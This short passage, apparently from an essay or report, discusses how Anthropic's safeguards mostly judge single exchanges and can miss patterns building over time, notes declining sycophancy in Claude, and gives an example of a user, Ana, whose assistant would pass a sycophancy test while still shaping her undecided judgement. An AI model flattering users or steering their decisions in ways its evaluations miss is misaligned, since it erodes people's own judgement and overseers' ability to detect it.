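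Anthropic's safeguards mostly work on single exchanges, so they can miss patterns that build up over a conversation or over months. Anthropic suggests studying individual users over time. It also reports that sycophancy has declined with each generation of Claude, but that reducing it further won't be enough, because people often hand over their judgement willingly. Ana's assistant could easily pass an evaluation for sycophancy, because she was undecided when she asked and had given it no opinion to agree with.
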